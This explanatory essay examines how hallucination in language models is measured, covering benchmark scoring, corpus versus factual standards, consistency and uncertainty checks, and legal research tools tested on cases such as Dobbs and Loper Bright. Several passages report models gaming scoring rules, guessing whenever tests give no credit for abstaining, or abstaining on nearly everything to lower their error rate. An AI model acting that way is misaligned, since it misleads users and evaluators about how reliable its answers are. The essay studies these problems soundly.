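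Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8 percent. Artificial Analysis reported that another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1 percent. A model that has learned little can get a rate this low by abstaining on nearly every question. *Behold Mythos!* reports the opposite pattern for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2: Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination. The firm's rate shows how often a model bluffs when it lacks an answer, while the share of attempts that are wrong is the better measure of how reliable its answers are.

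Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above 0, so it gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, published the same month, reported that only 4 of 40 models had positive scores, with Gemini 3 Pro the highest at 13. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later raised the top score on the original questions to 44. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Fable 5.2 still reached 67. There is little sign that models improved by memorising published questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that scores on its public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

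OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It reports the share of responses that contain any factual error and the share that repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually likely to produce hallucinations, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

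This is a factual standard with an unusual sample. People flag only the errors they notice, so myths that most users believe are probably rare in the set. The selection may also favour a new model over the ones it replaces, because the conversations were chosen for the older models' mistakes. The new model would do better on them even if it made just as many mistakes on other questions.

A laboratory's published rate can also change within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the September 3 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The first copy gave hallucination rates of 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By that evening the figures were 2 and 9.4 percent, and the next day the original figures were back. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's on the original figures and nearly five times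 on the temporary ones.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is as large as Astra's whole rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said that the system card gives "barely any details" about the company's internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers cannot judge how much of the change was due to chance. With 100 items, the standard error of a 4.2 percent rate is about 2 points, so a fall to 2 percent could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 items, the standard error is about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the same fall.

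| Test | What counts against the model | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | An answer that disagrees with Wikipedia or that the judge cannot verify | Attempts |
| SimpleQA, as Bang and colleagues read it | An incorrect answer | Attempts |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | An incorrect answer | All responses that are not correct |
| 100Q-Hard net score | An incorrect answer, subtracted from the correct ones | All questions |
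| User-flagged conversations (OpenAI) | A response with at least one factual error | All responses |

### Searching an open corpus

An evaluator can apply the corpus standard directly only if the training corpus is open to search. The evaluator splits a response into claims, finds documents in the corpus that bear on each claim, and decides whether those documents support it. OLMoTrace, the search tool for the open OLMo models, speeds up the search by finding passages of a response that occur word for word in the training data, but someone still has to read the matching documents to decide whether they support the claim.

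An exact search can return pages that deny a claim and miss pages that support it. If a model writes that people use only 10 percent of their brains, the search will also return pages containing "It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains." It will miss a page that words the same claim differently, for example that nine tenths of the brain lies idle. Exact search also fails when support is spread over two documents, as with Ana's birth in Peru, or over two sentences, as when a page gives someone's name in one and "she was born in Lima" in the next.

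Partial matches are also a problem. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* reports that GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. A real book is called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so a matching tool could find the first four of the seven words in thousands of documents. The researchers had to give their human labellers rules for such cases. A title that left out only the word "an" from a real subtitle counted as grounded, but one that left out the whole subtitle counted as hallucinated. They concede that for other kinds of claim, what counts as a hallucination may be unclear even with access to the whole training set.

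Such errors can easily outweigh the difference between the two standards. In the worked example, 72 answers have support in the corpus. If the search misses the support for 6 of them because the documents word it differently, the measured rate under the corpus standard rises from 20 percent to 26.7 percent (24 of 90), which is close to the factual rate of 27.8 percent only by coincidence. If the search instead finds all the real support but mistakes denials for support in 5 cases, the measured rate falls to 14.4 percent.

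The most reliable procedure seems to be finding candidate documents by text matching and having a reader judge them. Ravichander and colleagues did this on a small scale, examining ten documents for each wrong claim about a senator's university. The reader can be a language model, but then its errors affect the result, as the judge's errors do in HalluLens.

### Asking the same question again

Some methods look for signs of hallucination in the model's behaviour, without consulting a corpus or an encyclopedia. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* uses a method adapted from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who invented a story together are more likely to disagree on details than on yes-or-no answers.

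For each computer-science title that a model had listed, the researchers ran two tests:

- In a *direct query*, they asked the same model whether the title exists. They used three wordings, asked each one ten times, and recorded the share of answers that were yes.
- In an *indirect query*, they asked who wrote the work, in three separate sessions. The same model then estimated how far the three lists of authors overlapped.

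The lists of authors should agree across sessions if the model had learned about a real work, but it would probably make up new authors each time if it had made up the title. In the paper's example, a model attributed *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey* to Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and to Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

GPT-4 hallucinated 46.8 percent of its titles by the web-search labels, compared with 59.6 percent for ChatGPT and 76.7 percent for Llama-2-13B, the worst model. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, indirect queries scored 0.878 at separating GPT-4's real titles from its invented ones, and the best direct query scored 0.887. Combining direct and indirect queries worked best for every model, but no method was effective for the three weakest models.

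The method can fail when an invented title suggests an obvious guess. When the researchers asked GPT-4 three times who wrote the invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, it always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real book with the similar title. The method also fails in the other direction, when a model has learned a real title but not its authors.

When a model gives the same answer in every session, it has usually learned that answer from the corpus, so checking for agreement between answers is closer to the corpus standard than to the factual one. A myth that the model has learned thoroughly will pass the check. Because guesses vary between sessions, the check will also flag a guess that happens to be true.

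The worked example shows how much this matters. Imagine a perfect detector of missing support, which flags all 18 unsupported answers and nothing else. Judged against the facts, it catches 13 of the 25 false answers and wrongly flags 5 of the 65 true ones. Its score on the scale from 0.5 to 1 would be

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{13}{25} - \frac{5}{65}\right) \approx 0.72.$$

A researcher who tested it on factual labels might call it mediocre, although it does exactly what the corpus standard asks.

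### Measures of uncertainty

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. The simplest treats a low probability for the whole response as a warning. Other methods involve comparing several answers to the same question, examining the model's internal activity, or asking the model whether its answer is true. They tested these methods on the three HalluLens tasks and on RAGTruth, a set of responses in which people had marked every passage that the supplied text did not support.

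The results depended mainly on the task. On short Wikipedia questions, all six families of measures did better than chance, but on RAGTruth most were close to chance. A measure's rank on one task was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. For the same model, rankings on different tasks had an average correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. For different models on the same task, the correlation was 0.71 on long Wikipedia answers but 0.30 on the task about nonexistent things.

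On RAGTruth, response length predicted hallucination better than any uncertainty measure for Llama-2-13B, with a score of 0.75. Hallucinations appeared in 27 percent of its shortest responses and 85 percent of its longest, since a longer response has more chances to include one. Among responses of similar length, length barely predicted hallucination. Any measure that rises with length can therefore appear to detect hallucination when it mostly reflects length.

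The study covers three small models from 2023 because they were the only ones with both human labels in RAGTruth and token probabilities the researchers could access. Larger models may behave differently, but the weak results on RAGTruth have a plausible explanation that does not depend on size. A model can be confident in a statement it learned well in training even when the document in the prompt does not support it, so low uncertainty does not reliably show that the answer keeps to the document.

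Token probabilities reflect the training text even more directly than repeated answers do, because training adjusts them to fit that text. These probabilities should be low for many unsupported claims and high for a common myth. Yet Agnimo and colleagues, like Bang and colleagues, label short answers by comparing them with Wikipedia. Their scores therefore measure how well a signal from training predicts factual accuracy on Wikipedia's subjects, where the training text and the facts mostly agree. The scores are unlikely to hold for questions chosen because people commonly get them wrong.

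### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Abstention lowers the hallucination rate under either standard, but most tests give no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucination persists after post-training. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. In the worked example, the model gets 65 points. If it guessed on the 10 questions it skipped and got 1 right, it would get 66, but its factual hallucination rate would rise from 27.8 to 34 percent of attempts.

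"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential tests, in subjects including science, mathematics and programming. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10 and may grade "I don't know" lower than a fair response that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that adding a few specialised hallucination tests will not help much while developers compete mainly on tests that reward guessing.

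Their remedy is to change the main tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and would state that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and with $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

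Applied to the HalluLens results, the penalties reverse the order of the two leading models:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.3 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −77.3 | −3.2 | 0 |

This comparison is unfair to both models because their instructions didn't mention a penalty. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. A single model could then adapt to every threshold, whereas with an unstated penalty, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each be best for some users. There is some evidence that models respond to such instructions. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, allowing models to say "I don't know" removed most of the persistent, confident errors.

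Part of the proposal is already in use. Artificial Analysis and Anthropic use net scores that subtract one point for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for $t = 0.5$. These scores can change whether a new model counts as an improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web search, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy is higher, but its net score is slightly lower. However, these scores still come from separate tests of knowledge, while Kalai and colleagues asked for stated thresholds in the tests that developers already use to compare models, such as SWE-bench, which checks whether a model can repair software.

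One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title, but a single penalty treats them alike. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and answer that a penalty matched to real harm would differ for every application and group of users. They also concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers, omitted details and questions to the user. Some errors are also larger than others, as they acknowledge. Even with web search, a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

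A more serious limitation is that the rule may do little to prevent supported falsehoods. It makes a model abstain when its confidence is low, but a model that has learned a myth from thousands of pages may be confident enough to answer, and would lose points. Stated thresholds should therefore reduce unsupported guesses more than learned errors. In the worked example, they could remove many of the 13 answers that are false and unsupported, and some of the 5 that are true by luck, but leave most of the 12 supported falsehoods. The hallucination rate would then fall further under the corpus standard than under the factual one.

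The two standards also suggest different views of abstention. To someone who needs a fact, "I don't know" is equally unhelpful whether or not the training corpus contained the answer. Bang and colleagues count it as a fault if the corpus contained the answer and as the right response if it did not. Kalai and colleagues' rule depends only on the model's confidence, so it gives both abstentions 0 points. If the corpus is open, an evaluator could search it for answers to the 10 questions the model skipped. If it contained answers to 7 of them, a developer would have reason to work on the model's recall for those 7 and leave the other 3 abstentions alone.

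## What makes a statement of law correct

Legislatures and courts create most legal facts by writing them down. A three-year deadline for filing a lawsuit exists only because a legislature enacted it, whereas lead was poisonous before anyone wrote about it. If a model's training corpus contained every statute and binding court decision in force, each with its date and rank, the corpus standard and the factual standard would agree, at least on questions that some authority had settled. A claim about the law would be true if the corpus supported it and false if the corpus contradicted it.

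An ordinary training corpus mixes current statutes with repealed ones, and the highest court's opinions with trial judges' opinions, student essays and law firms' advertisements. Most of the facts that determine whether a legal text still has legal authority are not in the text itself.

### Rank, place, date and later treatment

Dahl and colleagues describe the three levels of US federal courts in the first version of their study of American case law. The Supreme Court's opinions bind all lower courts. The opinions of each of the thirteen courts of appeals bind the courts below it, usually those in one region. The opinions of the 94 district courts bind no other court. A search for matching words gives a sentence from a district court opinion the same weight as one from a Supreme Court opinion.

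Two courts of appeals can also answer the same question differently, and each answer is correct in its own region. This is why *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of legal research tools, includes test questions that name a place. One asks whether disability law in the Sixth Circuit requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Even an answer copied word for word from another circuit's opinion might be wrong in the Sixth.

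*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) puts these points into a formal model. In its example, a court has to decide a new case to which six earlier cases are relevant. Some were decided one way and some the other, so their texts conflict, as the documents about Ana's birthplace did. The model then adds the hierarchy of the courts, the order of the decisions and the exceptions under which a precedent stops binding. One of the six cases drops out because the Supreme Court later overruled it. Lawyers thus have official rules, which biographers lack, for deciding which of two conflicting documents counts.

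To apply those rules, someone has to know what happened to a case after the court decided it. An opinion's text doesn't change when a later court overrules it, so lawyers use citators, such as Shepard's Citations, which record how later courts have treated each case. Dahl and colleagues note that language models have trained on the text of American case law, which is in the public domain, but probably not on citator data.

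A model could in principle work out how later courts treated a precedent by reading their opinions. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested this on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases. They gave each model the full text of the overruling opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it overruled. The best model, a version of Gemini Pro, got 73 percent completely right, and GPT-5 got 71 percent. GPT-5 got 82 percent right for opinions since 1954 but 35 percent for those before 1882. These figures are out of date, since today's models are much stronger. When an opinion overruled two precedents, the models often named only one, and a corpus labelled with that error would list the other as good law.

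Knowing which law is current is not enough, because courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Chinese civil judgments issued after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. In its example, a court in 2023 hears a dispute over a guarantee given in 2016, and the older law may well govern it. There are exceptions, such as when the new law fills a gap in the old one.

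The researchers gave nine models the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claims, and asked which provisions applied. They scored the overlap between each model's list and the court's, and counted a provision as a match only if the version was also right. With reasoning switched on, every model scored above 70 percent on cases under the new Code and below 25 percent on cases under the old statutes. In 69 to 94 percent of the errors, the model applied the Code where older law governed. Yet the models scored 88 to 100 percent on a separate quiz that asked which statute a provision came from. A weak hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 14 to about 50 percent.

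These errors are hard to classify under the corpus standard. The training text presumably contains both versions of the law, so it supports every word of an accurate quotation from the new Code, but not the unstated claim that the quoted provision governs a guarantee from 2016. A full statement of law would read "On date $t$, in jurisdiction $j$, rule $r$ governs events of date $e$", but people usually state only the rule. An evaluator has to fill in the dates and jurisdiction from the question before judging the answer by either standard.

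### The "undue burden" test after Dobbs

For thirty years, federal courts judged abortion laws by a test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). A law was invalid if its purpose or effect was to create a substantial obstacle, called an "undue burden", for women seeking an abortion before the fetus could survive outside the womb. On June 24, 2022, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, along with *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had first recognised a constitutional right to abortion. Federal courts now apply rational-basis review, which is much easier for a state to pass. They presume that the law is valid and uphold it if the legislature could rationally have thought that it served a legitimate interest.

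If a model states today that federal courts test abortion laws for an undue burden, the claim is false, but a large corpus contains three decades of opinions, textbooks and news reports that support it. Oregon State University's teaching page *The Undue Burden Standard*, for example, is accurate as a record of the law in 1992. It reproduces the *Casey* opinion, in which the justices conclude that the essential holding of *Roe* "should be retained and once again reaffirmed".

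Under the corpus standard, the verdict depends on how the evaluator handles conflicting documents. If the evaluator requires only one supporting document, the false claim passes. Counting the documents on each side may well favour the false claim too, because the older texts had thirty years to accumulate. Ranking the documents by court produces a tie, since the Supreme Court decided both cases. The corpus standard agrees with the factual one only if the evaluator also uses the dates and the rule that a court's later decision can overrule its earlier one.

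A citator does not always prevent the error. More than a year after *Dobbs*, in a trial that they left out of their measured results, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about the standard for abortion laws. The tool gave the undue burden test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court has overturned and that the citator marked as good law. But the mark applied to the case as a whole, and the error came from relying on the passage that describes *Casey*.

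For this reason, Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter sense than computer scientists do. In computer science, an answer is usually grounded if it keeps to the documents supplied, even if those documents are irrelevant or inaccurate. Magesh and colleagues also require that the cited documents govern the legal question. An answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction is therefore misgrounded.

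*Dobbs* settles only what the federal Constitution requires. The Court returned the power to regulate abortion to "the people and their elected representatives", so someone who asks what a particular state allows needs an answer based on that state's own law. The statement "The undue burden test is no longer the law" is correct about the federal Constitution but does not answer that question.

### Deference to agencies after Loper Bright

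From 1984 to 2024, federal courts reviewed many agency decisions using the two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. A court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question in the statute. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency simply because the statute is ambiguous.

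The imbalance towards older text is even greater here. Federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that welcomed the ruling. The single sentence "Chevron is overruled" outweighs all of them, a result that no method that counts documents could reproduce.

However, an evaluator would also be wrong to treat everything connected with *Chevron* as overruled. The Court stated that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions still stand, including the air pollution decision in *Chevron* itself. Judges may still consult an agency's interpretation of a statute, and they must respect a statute that gives the agency discretion.

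| Claim about federal law | Early 2024 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Courts must accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute | Correct, with many exceptions | Incorrect |
| Courts may look to the agency's reading for guidance | Correct | Correct |
| The *Chevron* decision on air pollution is a valid precedent | Correct | Correct |
| A statute can leave some choices to an agency | Correct | Correct |

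The first claim was correct in early 2024, even though the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Lower courts were still bound by the precedent and kept applying it. A lawyer who judged the law only by the Supreme Court's recent practice would have given bad advice about a case in a lower court.

### Three kinds of legal hallucination, and conflicts between them

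Dahl and colleagues' three kinds of hallucination correspond to different legal tasks. A response that conflicts with the prompt might misdescribe an opinion that a lawyer asked the model to summarize. A response that conflicts with the facts misstates the law. A response can also depart from the training corpus. Dahl and colleagues' example of this is creative argument, which is not obviously a fault.

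They argue that developers may be unable to reduce all three at once. Their clearest example is a prompt with a false premise. A user might ask why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. She actually joined the majority. A model that accepts the premise has to invent a dissent, while one that corrects it contradicts the prompt. When Magesh and colleagues tested a Thomson Reuters research tool, it failed to correct a mistake about Ginsburg's vote in this case and added more false details.

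Conflicts also arise when a model has learned mainly from one jurisdiction and a user asks about another. If the model follows its corpus, it may report California's rule to someone in Wyoming. If it departs from the corpus to fit the question, it may make up a rule. Dahl and colleagues also ask what a model should do when legal rules conflict with each other. It can report the conflict, which adds material the user did not ask for, or give one rule and omit the other.

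These conflicts are sharpest when the answer has to be short and unqualified. A model can often avoid them by saying where each claim comes from. It can point out that Ginsburg joined the majority and still explain the arguments of the justices who did dissent. It can tell the user in Wyoming that it has found only California's rule, and when two rules conflict, it can give both and name the court that follows each. This makes the answer longer, and a user who wanted a yes or no may find it unhelpful. Some conflict remains if a lawyer deliberately asks the model to assume something false, for instance to prepare for an opponent's argument. The model should then follow the prompt, and its claims are best read as conditional on that assumption.

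Dahl and colleagues welcome new analogies in legal argument, and these are by definition missing from the corpus. A statement of law, by contrast, has to describe existing law accurately. Under the doctrine of precedent, courts base their decisions on earlier ones, so a lawyer who gets the content of those earlier decisions wrong has nothing to base an argument on.

A paragraph of legal argument often contains both new reasoning and claims about precedent. Suppose a model generates an argument that a court should treat a drone over a garden like a trespasser on foot, and the argument cites a case about a trespassing balloonist. The comparison may be new, and nobody can mark it true or false. But it is a matter of fact whether the case exists and what the court decided. An evaluator can therefore judge the claims about precedent by the factual standard and leave the comparison to the reader's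 judgment. Developers cannot separate the two as easily. They can raise a model's temperature, a setting that increases the chance of choosing less likely words. This makes the output more varied and can help produce new analogies, but Dahl and colleagues warn that it also makes hallucination more likely.

Which errors matter most also depends on who is asking. In the journal version of their article, Dahl and colleagues suggest that for people who represent themselves in court, it might be best to reduce errors about the law and departures from the corpus, even if the model then follows the prompt less closely. For sophisticated lawyers, who may be less vulnerable to such errors, the priorities might be reversed. For example, a tenant may wrongly believe that a missed payment ends every right to stay, and ask only how soon to move out. The most useful answer challenges that belief. A lawyer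 who asks for the strongest case for eviction wants the model to follow the request and can check the law separately.

The suggestion is plausible, but the task seems to matter more than who is asking. A lawyer who asks for a filing deadline needs the true date as much as the tenant does. Expertise protects lawyers only if they check the answer, and courts have sanctioned some who did not.

### Questions that no court has settled

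Magesh and colleagues point out that if a legal question is new or indeterminate, there may be no set of documents that definitively answers it. Philosophers of law have long disputed whether such a question has a correct answer. In *Chevron, Brand X, and Ronald Dworkin's Right-Answers Thesis* (Dorf on Law, 2024), the law professor Michael Dorf applies this dispute to the argument over *Chevron*.

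Ronald Dworkin held, at least in his early work, that the law provides a single right answer even in hard cases. His main argument was that judges almost never describe themselves as exercising discretion. They approach hard cases with the same tools as easy ones and present their decisions as what the law already required. For Dworkin, the right answer is the one that makes the legal materials cohere in light of fundamental principles of political morality.

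H. L. A. Hart held that legal rules have an "open texture", meaning that they settle ordinary cases but leave others undecided, where a judge has to choose. He accepted that judges talk as if the law dictated every result, but argued that this does not describe what they do.

The same disagreement divided the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright*. The majority wrote that statutes, "no matter how impenetrable", must have "a single, best meaning". Showalter (2025) reads this as a forceful rejection of the theory that law can run out. The Dispatch recounts that Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, had said at oral argument, "Sometimes law runs out".

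Dorf sides with Hart on this point. Courts must decide the cases before them, so even if a court always reaches an answer, that does not show that legal materials produced it. Dorf argues that judges turn to policy when those materials do not settle a case, and takes the justices' frequent splits along policy lines as proof. The splits are good evidence of how judges decide but weaker evidence that no right answer exists, because people also disagree along political lines about questions that have one. Dorf also points out that courts sometimes decline to decide a question because they can find no legal standard for it, which is hard to explain if the law always has an answer.

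If a statute could reasonably mean A or B and no court has ruled on which, the two views lead to different judgments of a model's answer.

| Answer before any ruling | Dworkin | Hart |
|---|---|---|
| "The statute means A" | Already true or false, though nobody can check it against a ruling | Not true yet |
| "The law does not settle this" | False | True |
| "No court has decided this" | True | True |

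On Dworkin's view, an unsettled legal question already has a correct answer, as the Riemann hypothesis did before its proof in November 2026, even if nobody can show it yet. But the legal answer also depends on principles of political morality, so the texts alone may not fix it, and even a complete corpus of law could lack support for it. On Hart's view, the question is more like one that the axioms leave open, and a court's ruling works like a new axiom. If a court chooses B, it may be wrong about the law on Dworkin's view, but on Hart's view its ruling makes B the law, provided that the rules left B open.

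An evaluator does not have to resolve this dispute. On either view, nobody can verify the answer before a court rules, so a model that answers "A" without qualification is overclaiming. "No court has decided this" is correct on both views, and the model can add the arguments for each reading.

### Predicting, arguing and stating the same rule

A model can present the same rule as a prediction, an argument or a plain statement of law. By the end of January 2024, the Supreme Court had heard arguments in *Loper Bright* but had not ruled.

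| Form | Claim made in January 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The Supreme Court will probably overrule *Chevron* | The Court did so in June |
| Argument | The Court should overrule *Chevron*, because a 1946 statute tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law" | The quotation is accurate, and the conclusion is a recommendation |
| Flat statement | Courts need not accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute | False then, true since June 28, 2024 |

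Dorf made the prediction that month, although he thought the Court would be mistaken. It concerned what a court would do, so it could be reasonable whatever the law required. The argument is open to dispute, but anyone can look up one of its premises. Only the flat statement misinformed people about the law they had to follow at the time. A training corpus from that month probably contained all three, since *Chevron*'s critics had been writing for years. If support from any document is enough, the false statement would meet the corpus standard along with the other two.

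The ruling makes it harder to judge whether the flat statement was correct. The majority wrote that *Chevron* had required courts to violate the 1946 statute, so in its view the statute had never called for deference. But the majority also accepted that *Chevron* bound lower courts until the Supreme Court overruled it. The flat statement was therefore wrong for anyone with a case in those courts in January 2024, and most people who ask a legal question need an answer that is correct in this sense.

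When federal judges must apply unclear state law, they predict what the state's courts would decide, which lawyers call an "Erie guess." They follow the state's highest court if it later decides otherwise. A model could answer unsettled legal questions the same way, naming the court and labeling the answer as a prediction.

Arguments are harder to recognise, because lawyers often write them as flat statements. If a lawyer writes in a brief that "the statute forbids this fee", the judge will read it as one side's position. But a tenant without a lawyer who gets the same sentence from a chatbot will probably take it as the law.

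## Tests of legal research tools and invented citations in court

Researchers who test language models on law mostly ask factual questions, such as who wrote an opinion or whether a court reversed a judgment, because an evaluator can mark the answers right or wrong. Published error rates still range from about 1 percent to 88 percent, partly because models have improved and partly because the tests count different things as errors.

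### Questions about 15,000 federal cases

Dahl and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on four models from 2023 that are now long out of date (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2). They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and designed fourteen tasks. In the easiest tasks, the models had to say whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the majority opinion. In harder ones, they had to supply a quotation, or the year in which a later decision overruled the case. The hardest included stating the case's central holding, the legal principle it stands for. The models answered more than 800,000 queries in total, without access to a legal database.

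For nine of the tasks, the researchers compared each answer with records in legal databases. The hallucination rate was the number of wrong answers divided by the number of queries. Abstentions did not count as hallucinations, but they were too rare to affect the rate much. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 58 percent, and Llama 2 had the highest, at 88 percent.

This is the factual standard, with the databases as the authority. The corpus standard would probably have given similar rates, because the models had trained on the text of American case law. For example, when a model named the wrong judge as an opinion's author, its answer contradicted the text of the opinion.

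Some of the rates are weak evidence of what the models had learned. Every case in the existence task was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. When asked whether two cases agree, the models were wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

For the other five tasks, including central holdings, the researchers had no records to check the answers against. They asked each question twice, using a setting that lets answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but this method misses errors that appear in both answers. For instance, GPT-4 tended to say that a lawsuit had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although many cases go back to a lower court.

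Dahl and colleagues therefore present these rates as lower bounds, including 63 percent for central holdings. But a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false, so the proven minimum share of false answers is half that, about 32 percent. The true rate was probably well above both figures. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, checked 300 of these statements of holdings by hand and found 42 free of hallucination, though the 300 may not be a random sample.

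In a separate experiment, Dahl and colleagues asked language models about dissents that no judge had written and about the overruling of cases that still stand. Llama 2 seemed to do best because it almost always rejected the false premise, but it often did so by saying that the case or the judge did not exist, when both did. The researchers counted these answers as successes because they were measuring only whether a model accepts a false premise, but under the factual standard such denials are hallucinations.

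### Grading commercial tools by hand

In late 2023 and early 2024, the two dominant American legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, introduced research tools that retrieve material from the publishers' own databases. Magesh and colleagues tested three of them in spring 2024 and published the final results in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters tools, AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides and articles by Thomson Reuters lawyers.

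The researchers collected 202 questions and registered them before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. The set included 80 general research questions, 70 that depended on a place or date, 22 with a false premise and 30 about simple facts. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first labels, graded 48 of the answers and agreed with those labels on 85 percent of them.

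Magesh and colleagues classify an answer as incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct answer is *grounded* if valid sources support its main claims, *misgrounded* if it cites sources that do not support them, and *ungrounded* if it cites no sources. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete, and only correct, grounded answers count as accurate.

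| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | About 17% | About 46% |

All three tools hallucinated on a smaller share of questions than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI on this measure only because it seldom gave a complete answer. When either Thomson Reuters tool responded, its answer was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

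The measure also penalises long answers, since one false statement is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Westlaw also reasoned incorrectly about the documents in 61 percent of its hallucinations. In one answer, it said a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court had only been describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause was poor retrieval, which contributed to 47 percent of its hallucinations.

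### What "hallucination-free" citations guarantee

Magesh and colleagues illustrate misgrounding with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. Suppose a tool answers yes and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 decision on police questioning. The answer is true, and any large training corpus supports it, so neither the corpus standard nor the factual standard counts it as hallucinated. But the citation implies a second claim, that *Miranda* supports the answer. That claim is false and has no support in the corpus, so both standards count it as hallucinated if the evaluator lists it separately.

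In the test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about car searches in California. Its answer was that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search places where the driver could have hidden a wallet. It cited *People v. Lopez*, which overruled the earlier case allowing such searches.

| Answer | The cited case exists | It supports the statement | The statement is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
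| Same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car searches, citing *Lopez* | Yes | No | No |
| Same-sex marriage, citing an invented case | No | No | Yes |

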